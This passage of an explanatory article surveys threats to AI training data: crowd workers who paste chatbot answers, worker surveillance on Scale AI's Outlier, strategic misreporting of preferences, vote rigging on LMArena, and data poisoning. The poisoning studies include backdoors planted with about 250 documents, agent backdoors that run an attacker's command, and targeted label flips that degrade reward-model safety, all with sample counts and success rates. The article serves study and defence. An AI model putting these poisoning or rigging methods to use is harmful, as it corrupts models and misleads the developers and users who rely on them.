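How much this protects depends on how well the requester's chatbot stands in for the one the cheats used. The strong assumptions are that once the requester knows its own chatbot's answer, a cheat's pasted answer reveals almost nothing more about the truth or about other cheats' pasted answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that under these assumptions no strategy can beat honest work by more than a small margin. A weaker assumption is enough against what they call naive strategies, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and guesses or copies the rest. It requires only that, after allowing for the requester's chatbot, two honest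 workers' answers are more closely related than two chatbot answers are, or than a chatbot answer and an honest one.

### How well it finds cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two sets of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers marked 3,459 social media comments about political news as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers on each comment. The second had 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, rated from 0 to 4 by two ordinary labellers and two experts recruited through Prolific. The machine labels came from five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, and small models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

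The strong assumptions generally failed. Even when the cheat and the requester used the same model, separate runs shared information that a third run did not account for. The weaker assumption generally held as long as the requester chose the same model as the cheats. On one set of labels, GPT-4's answers had more in common with a human's than two experts' answers had with each other. After accounting for a separate run of GPT-4, the two experts' answers had more in common.

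Since nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4's labels, some guessed in proportion to how common each label was, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows how often a randomly chosen honest worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat, a measure known as AUC. Chance alone would give 0.5.

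| Labels | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new mechanism is barely better than correlated agreement for abusive comments but much better for preferences, which matter most to AI developers. It is also more consistent across different mixtures of cheats. On the preference data, its 10th-percentile AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.43 or lower for each of the older methods. An AUC below 0.5 means that the cheats tended to outscore the honest workers. Dawid and Skene's method often did better when all the cheats were guessing or repeating the most common label. It also works well when few workers use chatbots or when those who do all use different models, because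 their answers then differ from most of the others.

The requester needs a chatbot's answers to only some of the questions. Answers to half of the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the combinations of labels and models, and answers to a fifth were sometimes enough. If the requester doesn't know which chatbot the cheats prefer, it can calculate a score against each likely one and keep the lowest score.

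An AUC of 0.85 is still a poor basis for dismissing people. If the scores of honest workers and cheats form two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 80% of the cheats also flags 27% of the honest workers. Among 1,000 workers of whom 100 are cheating, the requester would dismiss 80 cheats and about 240 honest people. In Zhang and colleagues' own data, some of the original workers also scored below the average cheat. They suggest that those workers may have had harder questions or may have been cheating.

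The models in the test are also several generations old. If a newer chatbot predicts people's preferences better, honest workers have less to add to its answers, and the gap between their scores and cheaters' scores should narrow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that where machines are much better than people at a task, the mechanism could reward the wrong correlations.

Arbitrary cheating is harder to stop. A worker might judge each comment properly, look up the chatbot's answer, and then report "toxic" if either says so. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this earns more than honest reporting. Two workers' own judgements match reliably when they are "not toxic", and their chatbots' answers match reliably when they are "toxic", so combining the two sources makes the workers agree more often than honest reports would. The gain comes from any connection between the two chatbots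 that the requester has not accounted for. If that connection has size d, the gain can be at least 8d². With d = 0.1, each worker gains at least 8 points per 100 questions, which is more than careful work earns altogether in the example above.

A lazy worker has no reason to blend honest answers with a chatbot's, because doing so takes all the effort of honest work plus the use of a chatbot. A group that wants to maximise its income or distort the labels would have a reason, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching it may take a substantial number of independently verified answers. Their mechanism does pay something to a worker who reads the chatbot's answers and corrects the wrong ones, even if most of the submitted labels match the chatbot's, because the score measures those corrections.

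### Users who have no contract

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their customers by occasionally showing them two replies and asking which is better. The companies can't fine them or withhold a bonus. Cai and Li point out that gold questions and repeated questions don't suit this setting either, because the customers choose what to ask.

Cai and Li's solution is to have two different models write the replies. If one is known to be better, a user who reads carefully should choose its replies more often than a user who clicks at random. Suppose people who pay full attention prefer the stronger model's reply 74% of the time. Under Cai and Li's attentiveness formula, an attentive user (η = 0.98) chooses the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and an inattentive user (η = 0.2) in about 27. A cut-off halfway between them misclassifies about 8% of each type of user. If the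 models are equally good, both users choose each model about 25 times, so the method cannot tell them apart.

A program estimates how attentiveness is distributed among all the users, and then how attentive each one probably is. It needs outside information, because someone who picks one model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when the models differ slightly in quality, or barely attentive when they differ greatly. Cai and Li therefore assume that the company knows how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model, which it could learn by asking experts to judge a few dozen pairs. They also assume that this figure is the same for everyone.

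They tested the method on simulated users, in most experiments 400 users making 50 comparisons each. They used a reward model to simulate attentive judgement and random choices to simulate inattention. They then used DPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model, once on all the labels and once on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. On one set of prompts, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 63% to 67% when a fifth of the users were careless, and from 58% to 64% when attentiveness varied more smoothly. On a second set, the win rate rose from 67% to 73% in the first case and from 67% to 68% in the second.

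The best pair of models had a moderate gap in quality. When the models were equally good, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although knowing exactly which users were attentive would have raised it to 67%. Filtering raised the win rate from 60% to 64% with the moderate gap of 74%, and from 58% to 64% with a very large gap. A large gap makes careless users easier to find, but it also makes the weaker replies so bad that they are less useful in training. The right number of users to discard also depends on how many are careless, since a strict cut-off throws away good labels.

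These simulated users were careless in exactly the way the formula assumes, so the gains are probably overstated. When all users have made the same number of comparisons and share the same expected preference, the method effectively ranks them by how often they chose the stronger model. It would discard an attentive user who honestly prefers the weaker model's shorter or plainer replies. This is the minority-taste problem again, except that here the user loses influence instead of money. Cai and Li suggest that companies could reward attentive users with credits or badges, but that would give users a reason to learn the stronger model's style and click on it without reading.

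### What detection costs contributors

Programs that detect machine-written text look for statistical patterns in the wording, so they can't check multiple-choice labels. On written work, their usefulness depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of chatbot text and 5% of human text. If a third of submissions come from a chatbot, about 10% of the flagged submissions were written by people. If only 1% do, the rate Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, that share rises to 85%.

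Reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use AI detectors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes an instruction telling them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". That is sensible advice, but reviewers can still make mistakes, and workers can hardly answer evidence they are never shown.

A requester can limit the harm by having a person recheck the work of low-scoring workers, or by giving doubtful labels less weight in training. Honest workers then don't lose the job over a low score, but cheats can also keep working.

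Watching people work, through keystroke logs or random screenshots, gives stronger evidence than studying what they submit. Employers can collect this information about everyone throughout the day.

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb (the European Centre for Digital Rights) announced five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform. The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that two went to the Austrian authorities and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch. Noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and that its "far-reaching workplace surveillance" violates their right to data protection.

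The complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to the complaints, none received an answer. According to Social Mag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d'Outlier*, the technical findings cover only the sessions that the complainants examined, not every account.

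Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said that workers know about its practices and consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It said that a separate program records screen activity on certain projects, and that contributors choose to switch it on. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) gives more detail from terms that Outlier published in August 2026. On selected projects, the program takes about one screenshot a minute and sometimes records video. Outlier warns in the terms that it may capture private messages and information about other people. Such consent doesn't mean much if workers who refuse lose the project.

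Some of the monitoring addresses a real problem, the trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch uncovered. Its reporter posed as a Spaniard in a WhatsApp group that sold "verified Outlier accounts" and heard from a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted someone in Spain to open an account for him to use. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* says that the company may collect selfies, images of identity documents and facial measurements when people sign up and at regular intervals afterwards. A single check at sign-up would do little about the trade in accounts, because only a later check would show that a different person was doing the work.

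Quality control seems much less likely to require trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, which noyb says had access to workers' contact details and IP addresses. Noyb argues that both the trackers and the face checks break the European rule that a company may collect only the data it needs. taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs* says the regulators will probably take at least several months to decide.

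Outlier's bonuses may also cause some of the carelessness that its monitoring is supposed to catch. In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, cites interviews with workers about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves about seven minutes for each task if the worker doesn't sleep. Such a deadline gives workers a good reason to use a chatbot, and screen recording won't reveal one on a separate phone.

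## Can contributors steer a model by misreporting their preferences, alone or in groups?

Whether a contributor can steer a model by lying about which answers they prefer depends on how the requester combines people's reports.

Suppose five people rate how detailed a model's answers should be, and the requester uses the average. Their true ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which average 4.4. The last rater can bring the average to 8 by reporting 26. If the form accepts nothing above 10, they can raise it only to 4.8. A limited scale therefore prevents most of the damage, but the rater can still move the average closer to their preference by exaggerating.

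The median, the middle rating, is 4 whether the last rater reports 8 or 26. They can move it only by reporting less than 4, which takes it further from what they want. The median is strategyproof, meaning nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, as long as everyone prefers results closer to their own rating. Collusion among the five doesn't help either. The raters at 5 and 8 can't raise the median together because both already report above it, and any deal between raters on opposite sides that moved the median would make one of them worse off.

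Fake accounts do help a rater move the median. If the last rater opens four Sybil identities and reports 8 from each, the ratings become 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 8, and the median is 8. All five 8s are the rater's honest opinion, so using the median removes the reward for lying, but a rater can still gain by voting more than once.

### Why pooled labels reward lying

Most preference labels are choices between two answers, not numerical scores. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when a developer pools such labels from people with different tastes, without regard to who gave which, the reward model ranks the answers by the Borda count. This old voting rule scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), developers end up using this rule even when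 they mean to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences.

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three labellers prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. They compare every pair equally often. The table shows how often each answer wins, first when everyone is honest and then when the two supporters of B falsely mark C as better than A.

| Answer | Average win rate, all honest | Average win rate, two labellers lying |
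|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B now comes first, although three of the five labellers prefer A. The two liars told the truth in every comparison that included B, so a requester checking those labels for unfair favouring of B would find nothing wrong.

### How much damage one labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for methods that keep each labeller's data separate. It assumes that every answer has measurable features and that a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of them. A labeller who lies picks false weights and labels every comparison as a person with those weights would.

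Their simplest example has two labellers and two possible answers, each scored on two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Answer A scores ½ on each, while B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, so A is worth ½ to each of them, while B is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. A system that maximises total value picks A, which totals 1 compared with ¾ for B.

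Suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. By their reported weights, A is worth ½ − ½ = 0 to them and B is still worth ¾. The reported total for A falls to ½, below B's ¾, so the system picks B. The first labeller's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the least satisfied labeller. A labeller can exploit it with the same lie, by pretending that the compromise leaves them with nothing.

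The damage can be far worse. Suppose ten labellers each care about accuracy with a weight of 0.1, and answer A scores 0.990 for accuracy, so A is worth 0.990 to them in total. An eleventh labeller cares only about warmth. Answer B scores 0.1 for warmth, nothing for accuracy and 0.995 for rhyme, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to care only about rhyme, with the maximum weight of 1, B wins by 0.995 to 0.990, even though it is worth only 0.1 to that labeller and nothing to the other ten.

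Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof uses a worst case in which the honest labellers have weak preferences and the liar claims the strongest preference allowed. It does not show that this happens often.

### What it costs to rule out lying

If a requester gives up on finding the best total and uses only a strategyproof rule, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, the available rules are very crude. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s for cases where voters may rank three or more options in any order. A strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. If chance is allowed, the rule must be a lottery over rules of those two kinds.

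Suppose 100 labellers each have a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. The compromise has a total value of 99, but a rule that follows one labeller, even one drawn at random, picks that person's favourite, which has a total value of 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that, with k labellers, any strategyproof form of RLHF can end up with only 1/k of the best possible total. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule itself.

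This result did not apply to the median in the rating example because the options lay along a line and everyone preferred options closer to their own rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues try to avoid the result in a similar way, by assuming that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. Their method is called the pessimistic median.

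1. It estimates each labeller's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, which shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
3. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights. Because of the margins, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. It scores each possible model by the least favourable medians in the range, and picks the model with the best score.

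If the requester knew everyone's weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. If a model's warmth can be adjusted independently of its other traits, the model should be as warm as possible when the median weight on warmth is positive and as cold as possible when the median is negative. A labeller who likes warmth already has a positive weight, so exaggerating it can't change the sign of the median.

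With estimated weights, small errors can push a median across zero and give labellers some reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from lying is at most

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of labellers, n the number of comparisons each person makes, δ the probability that the bound fails and C a constant. κ is large if a person's comparisons reveal little about some features. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many comparisons from each person.

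With k labellers each making n comparisons, the bound on the model's shortfall from the best possible average has two parts. The first is proportional to 1/√k, so it shrinks as labellers are added. The second is proportional to k/√n, so if the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep it from growing.

These requirements are hard to meet for a real chatbot. If a reward model used 1,000 features, √(d/n) would fall to 0.1 only after 100,000 comparisons per person, whereas Cai and Li's simulated users made 50. Features are also hard to set independently, since a model can hardly give much more detail without writing longer answers.

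The first part of the bound also relies on the median approaching the average as more labellers join, which may not happen if opinion is lopsided. If 60% of people give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6, but the median stays at −1 however many people the requester asks. A median also gives no protection against someone who controls most of the accounts.

### When choices act as votes

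People can exaggerate in these models because the models measure the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses. Someone with a mild preference for an answer would normally pick it only somewhat more often than the alternative, so they can appear to care far more by picking it every time. If everyone chose with perfect consistency, nobody could exaggerate this way, and each label would be a simple vote.

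Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof in that case. They again assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and that the model later faces the same mix of comparisons as in training. The trained model then gives everyone the same average benefit as a system that settles each comparison by drawing a labeller at random and following their choice. A labeller who lies only makes that system choose the answer they like less whenever it draws them.

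This result differs from the Borda example, where consistent labellers gained by lying, because the developer uses the scores differently. In the Borda example, the top-scoring answer always wins, so a small change in the scores can change the outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the gap between the answers' scores. The lie about A and C would then make the model choose C over A more often, which the liars don't want, and they would gain nothing elsewhere in return. The incentive to lie returns if the developer trains the model to produce the highest-scoring answer every time.

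Ghafouri and colleagues found that real labellers are also far from consistent, so the result describes a limiting case. A labeller with a mild preference can still gain by acting as if it were strong.

Counting votes also ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following random labellers can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the greatest possible total benefit when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems, where the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the possible benefit.

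The theorem covers only one person acting alone, so two people can still gain by trading votes. Suppose two labellers disagree about both code and poetry, and one cares three times as much about code while the other cares three times as much about poetry. If both vote the first labeller's way on code and the second's way on poetry, each gains three units for every one they give up, and each misreports their preference in half the comparisons. The trade may hurt other people, but it also shows which subject matters more to each labeller, which honest votes would not.

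### Charging people for their influence

A requester can instead let people report strong preferences and charge them for the effect on everyone else. Haoran Sun and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2024, building on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory. Each participant pays an amount equal to how much better off the others would have been without them.

In the example of detail and warmth, the first labeller's lie switched the answer from A to B. The second labeller would have got ½ if the first had not taken part and now gets nothing, so the first must pay ½. The lie was worth only ¼ to the first labeller, who is therefore better off telling the truth.

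Labellers can have to pay even when they report honestly. When both labellers tell the truth, the system picks A, but it would have picked B if only the first labeller had taken part. The second labeller therefore pays ¼ for changing the choice.

In Sun and colleagues' setting, groups that want a model fine-tuned report their reward models and pay the developer. This arrangement suits companies sharing a model better than raters earning an hourly wage, although a requester could deduct the charge from a rater's fixed fee. The payment rule also assumes that participants can put a money value on the model's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

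A labeller can also easily avoid the charge with a second account. If the first labeller tells the same lie from two accounts, the system would still pick B if either account were removed. Since neither account changes the outcome by itself, the labeller pays nothing.

Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan's method, also from 2024, changes people's influence instead of their pay. In each round, the system takes a weighted average of labellers' feedback, then gives more weight to those who prove more accurate. Hao and Duan show that truthful feedback is then the best strategy. They also show that the total loss over T rounds, compared with following the most accurate labeller, grows in proportion to √T. With a plain average, it grows in proportion to T. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the loss would be 100 with their method and 10,000 with a plain average.

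This works only if the questions have correct answers and people stay long enough to care about their future weight. When tastes differ, the system may treat an unusual preference as an error. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that Hao and Duan assume labellers want to influence the estimated preferences, whereas real people presumably care about how the finished model behaves.

### Rigging votes on public leaderboards

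Researchers have measured coordinated misreporting most thoroughly on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, so its rankings share the weaknesses of the Borda count. A high rank is good publicity, which gives companies and their supporters a motive to cheat.

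Bettors also have a financial motive to misreport their preferences. A market listed on Polymarket Explorer, *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, pays out according to the Arena leaderboard, and people have traded about $89,000 on it.

Hiding the models' names does little to stop cheating, because models have recognisable writing styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a reply came from a chosen model, mostly from the words in the reply. They then used about 1.7 million real past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the favoured model seems to be present.

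| Move | Votes needed | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send far more prompts than votes because the site picks the two models at random from a long list. Models near the bottom of the ranking are easier to move because they have fewer genuine votes.

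An attacker can raise a model's ranking by rigging votes between other models. In the Borda example, the supporters of B helped it by lying about A and C. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the Arena's past votes. When the attacker knew every model's identity and cast 20,000 rigged votes, voting only in comparisons that included the favoured model raised it about four places on average, while rigging every comparison raised it about ten. Even when the site never showed the favoured model, rigging the other comparisons raised it five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place.

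Honest votes can distort a ranking too. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who choose prompts that suit the favoured model and then vote for whichever reply is better. Models rose by up to 15 places, as when prompts in Hungarian took Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and as few as 500 extra prompts could change a model's rank. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because the attackers vote honestly. Results like Wojtowicz and colleagues' don't cover this attack, because they assume that the training comparisons match the model's later use.

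Companies can also enter extra models. Adding ten copies of a model that usually loses to the favoured model but beats that model's rivals raised some favoured models by up to 15 places. Combining copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 votes on 55 models and found that false votes amounting to less than 2% of that total could move a model up two or three places. The number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of real ones, so the same gain on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, would take up to about 100,000 false votes. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much easier to manipulate.

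### How well the defences work

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on a site with no protection would cost about $440, nearly all of it spent on building the program that recognises the model. Defences work by raising the cost of each account and each prompt. If the site ignored votes on repeated prompts, an attacker would have to prepare a new prompt for each vote, at about $2.20 per prompt. Moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 206,000 prompts and cost about $450,000.

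A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches attackers who vote at random when their model is absent, but not those who vote in line with the published ranking. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking would expose the second group, but it would also mislead honest readers.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a clear favourite, but their best attacks still gained six or seven places under the strictest filter they tested. When they mixed about 20% normal votes into one of these attacks, its detection rate in a test for suspicious users fell to 20%, and it lost less than 15% of its effect.

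Fleisig and colleagues tested a change to the ranking formula instead. The Pacific states of Kiribati and Nauru both use forms of the Borda count in elections, but Nauru's gives much less weight to differences among a voter's lower choices. Political scientists have found that tactics that work in Kiribati seem far less effective in Nauru. A similar weighting cut the largest gain from adding copies of models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The change therefore limits extreme cases without reducing small ones. To counter manipulation through the choice of prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

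Huang and colleagues told the Arena's operators about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In a note published with the paper in January 2025, the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. At least one bettor has since claimed publicly to have rigged votes for profit. The operators answered that their defences filter out such votes, and no public evidence shows who is right. The studies show how many votes an attack would take if the site counted them, but they don't measure how many false votes the site has counted.

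Sites that pay for comparisons cover part of an attacker's costs. Yupp paid roughly $1 to $5 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*. At those rates, people who wanted money had more reason to click quickly than to favour a particular model. There is no well-documented case of anyone rigging Yupp's comparisons to promote a model.

### When coordination is legitimate

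People can coordinate what they tell an algorithm without cheating. Drivers for the delivery company DoorDash urged one another to decline low-paying orders so that its software would offer more money. They weren't pretending to be other people, and each had a right to refuse the work.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues worked out how large a group must be to influence a model that learns from its members' data. One strategy is to plant a signal by having every member add the same unusual feature to their data and pair it with the outcome the group wants.

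A group's influence depends more on how rare its signal is than on how many members it has. Suppose 100 of 100,000 freelancers add an odd phrase to their CVs and list the same skill. If one in 10,000 of the other CVs contains the phrase, about 10 outsiders use it, and the group accounts for 91% of the CVs that contain it. A model that learns the pattern will associate the phrase with the skill. If one in ten of the other CVs contains the phrase, the group's share is 1%, and the group has almost no influence.

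Hardt and colleagues tested this on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. The results closely followed their theory, and very small groups could control how the model classified CVs that contained the signal. In a 2024 study, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who add a little-known artist's song to carefully chosen positions in their own playlists. Groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations for other songs hardly changed.

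An attacker could use the same techniques, so their legitimacy depends on who uses them and for what. The fans and freelancers are real people, each counted once, who change data about themselves to affect how a platform treats them. Paid raters who agree to submit false labels have a weaker case, because they are paid for their honest judgement and the model's users may be harmed. Raters who jointly refuse badly paid tasks, or who openly tell the requester that its guidelines are wrong, don't deceive anyone.

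Groups can also interfere with one another. In 2025, Aditya Karan and colleagues simulated two groups acting on the same system and found that the second reduced the first's success by as much as 75%.

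## How many poisoned contributions does it take to change a model?

In published experiments, the number ranges from fewer than a hundred to more than 50,000. It depends mainly on whether the bad contributions push the model in the same direction and whether honest ones counteract them.

### Random errors mostly cancel out

Random errors, like inattention in Cai and Li's formula, pull the share of labels favouring the better answer towards 50%. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If raters reverse 10% of the labels at random, 74% still favour A, and if they reverse 30%, 62% do. The gap between the two answers' scores in a reward model shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 with 10% reversed and to 0.49 with 30%, but A still scores higher. With enough labels, the preference for A disappears only when half of them are wrong.

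Wu reversed random labels in a public set of 160,800 pairs of answers and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the signal's strength as the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers. Halving that gap required reversing 16.3% of the labels (about 26,000) for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% (about 52,000) for a model with 2 billion.

Ordinary tests would miss much of this damage. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy on fresh pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model's verdict changed on 11% of them. Nearly as many verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The models also relied more on an answer's length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

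The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers was therefore probably right to doubt that this had much effect. One such person among 300 equally busy raters reverses about 0.3% of the labels.

### Some labels matter more than others

Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the clearest difference in quality left most of the signal intact, while reversing the pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed it. Honest raters are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so their mistakes may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

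Someone who wants to damage one particular ability needs far fewer labels. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two datasets about safety. To find the pairs that did most to teach the model to prefer safe answers, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They then reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows how the model with one billion parameters scored on a standard safety test. Before any tampering, it scored 92.3.

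| Labels reversed | Approximate number | Safety score, random pairs | Safety score, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 510 | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| 2.5% | 2,550 | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| 5% | 5,100 | 92.8 | 71.8 |

Reversing 5% of the labels lowered the score of a model with three billion parameters from 94.9 to 75.1. Neither this model nor the other one tested got worse at judging ordinary conversation, so a requester who tested only that would have seen nothing wrong.

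A rater could hardly carry out this attack. Shi and colleagues needed access to the whole dataset and the inner workings of a reward model to choose the pairs. Someone who labels a random 1% of the data would see about five of the 510 most useful pairs. An employee or an intruder who can edit the finished dataset could carry out the attack more easily. Shi and colleagues measured only the reward model's judgement and did not train a chatbot with it.

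### Why the number can matter more than the share

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

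The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The tiny percentage is misleading because it counts all the text that has nothing to do with the trigger phrase. If the phrase appears nowhere else, the poisoned documents make up 100% of the text that contains it, however much clean text the developer adds. Clean text may slowly weaken what the model has learned, but it doesn't teach the model that something else should follow the phrase. The freelancers who put an odd phrase in their CVs benefited from the same effect.

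Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the stage that uses contractors most. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined how often this worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

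success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. It did so more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The threshold fell from 90 to 20 when they made larger adjustments to the model during training.

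The backdoor planted during pretraining made models produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not show that it would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. When they gave the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 corrective examples, the German backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. In an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, similar training almost eliminated it. But they had aimed those examples at the behaviour they planted, and a real developer would not know what to correct. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code.

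Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later planted a more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. Larger models were more vulnerable. The largest, with four billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

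But 0.1% of that dataset is roughly half a million documents. A different, rarer trigger had a success rate of 20% with the full amount of poison and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Since Hu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, their experiment can't show whether the drop came from the smaller number of poisoned documents or their smaller share of the dataset. Either way, the 250-document result can't be used to predict how many documents a more harmful behaviour requires.

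In some cases the share of poisoned examples clearly matters more than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poisoned examples to give models a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A likely reason is that the poison had no trigger and was spread over ordinary requests, so it competed with clean examples of the same kind of request.

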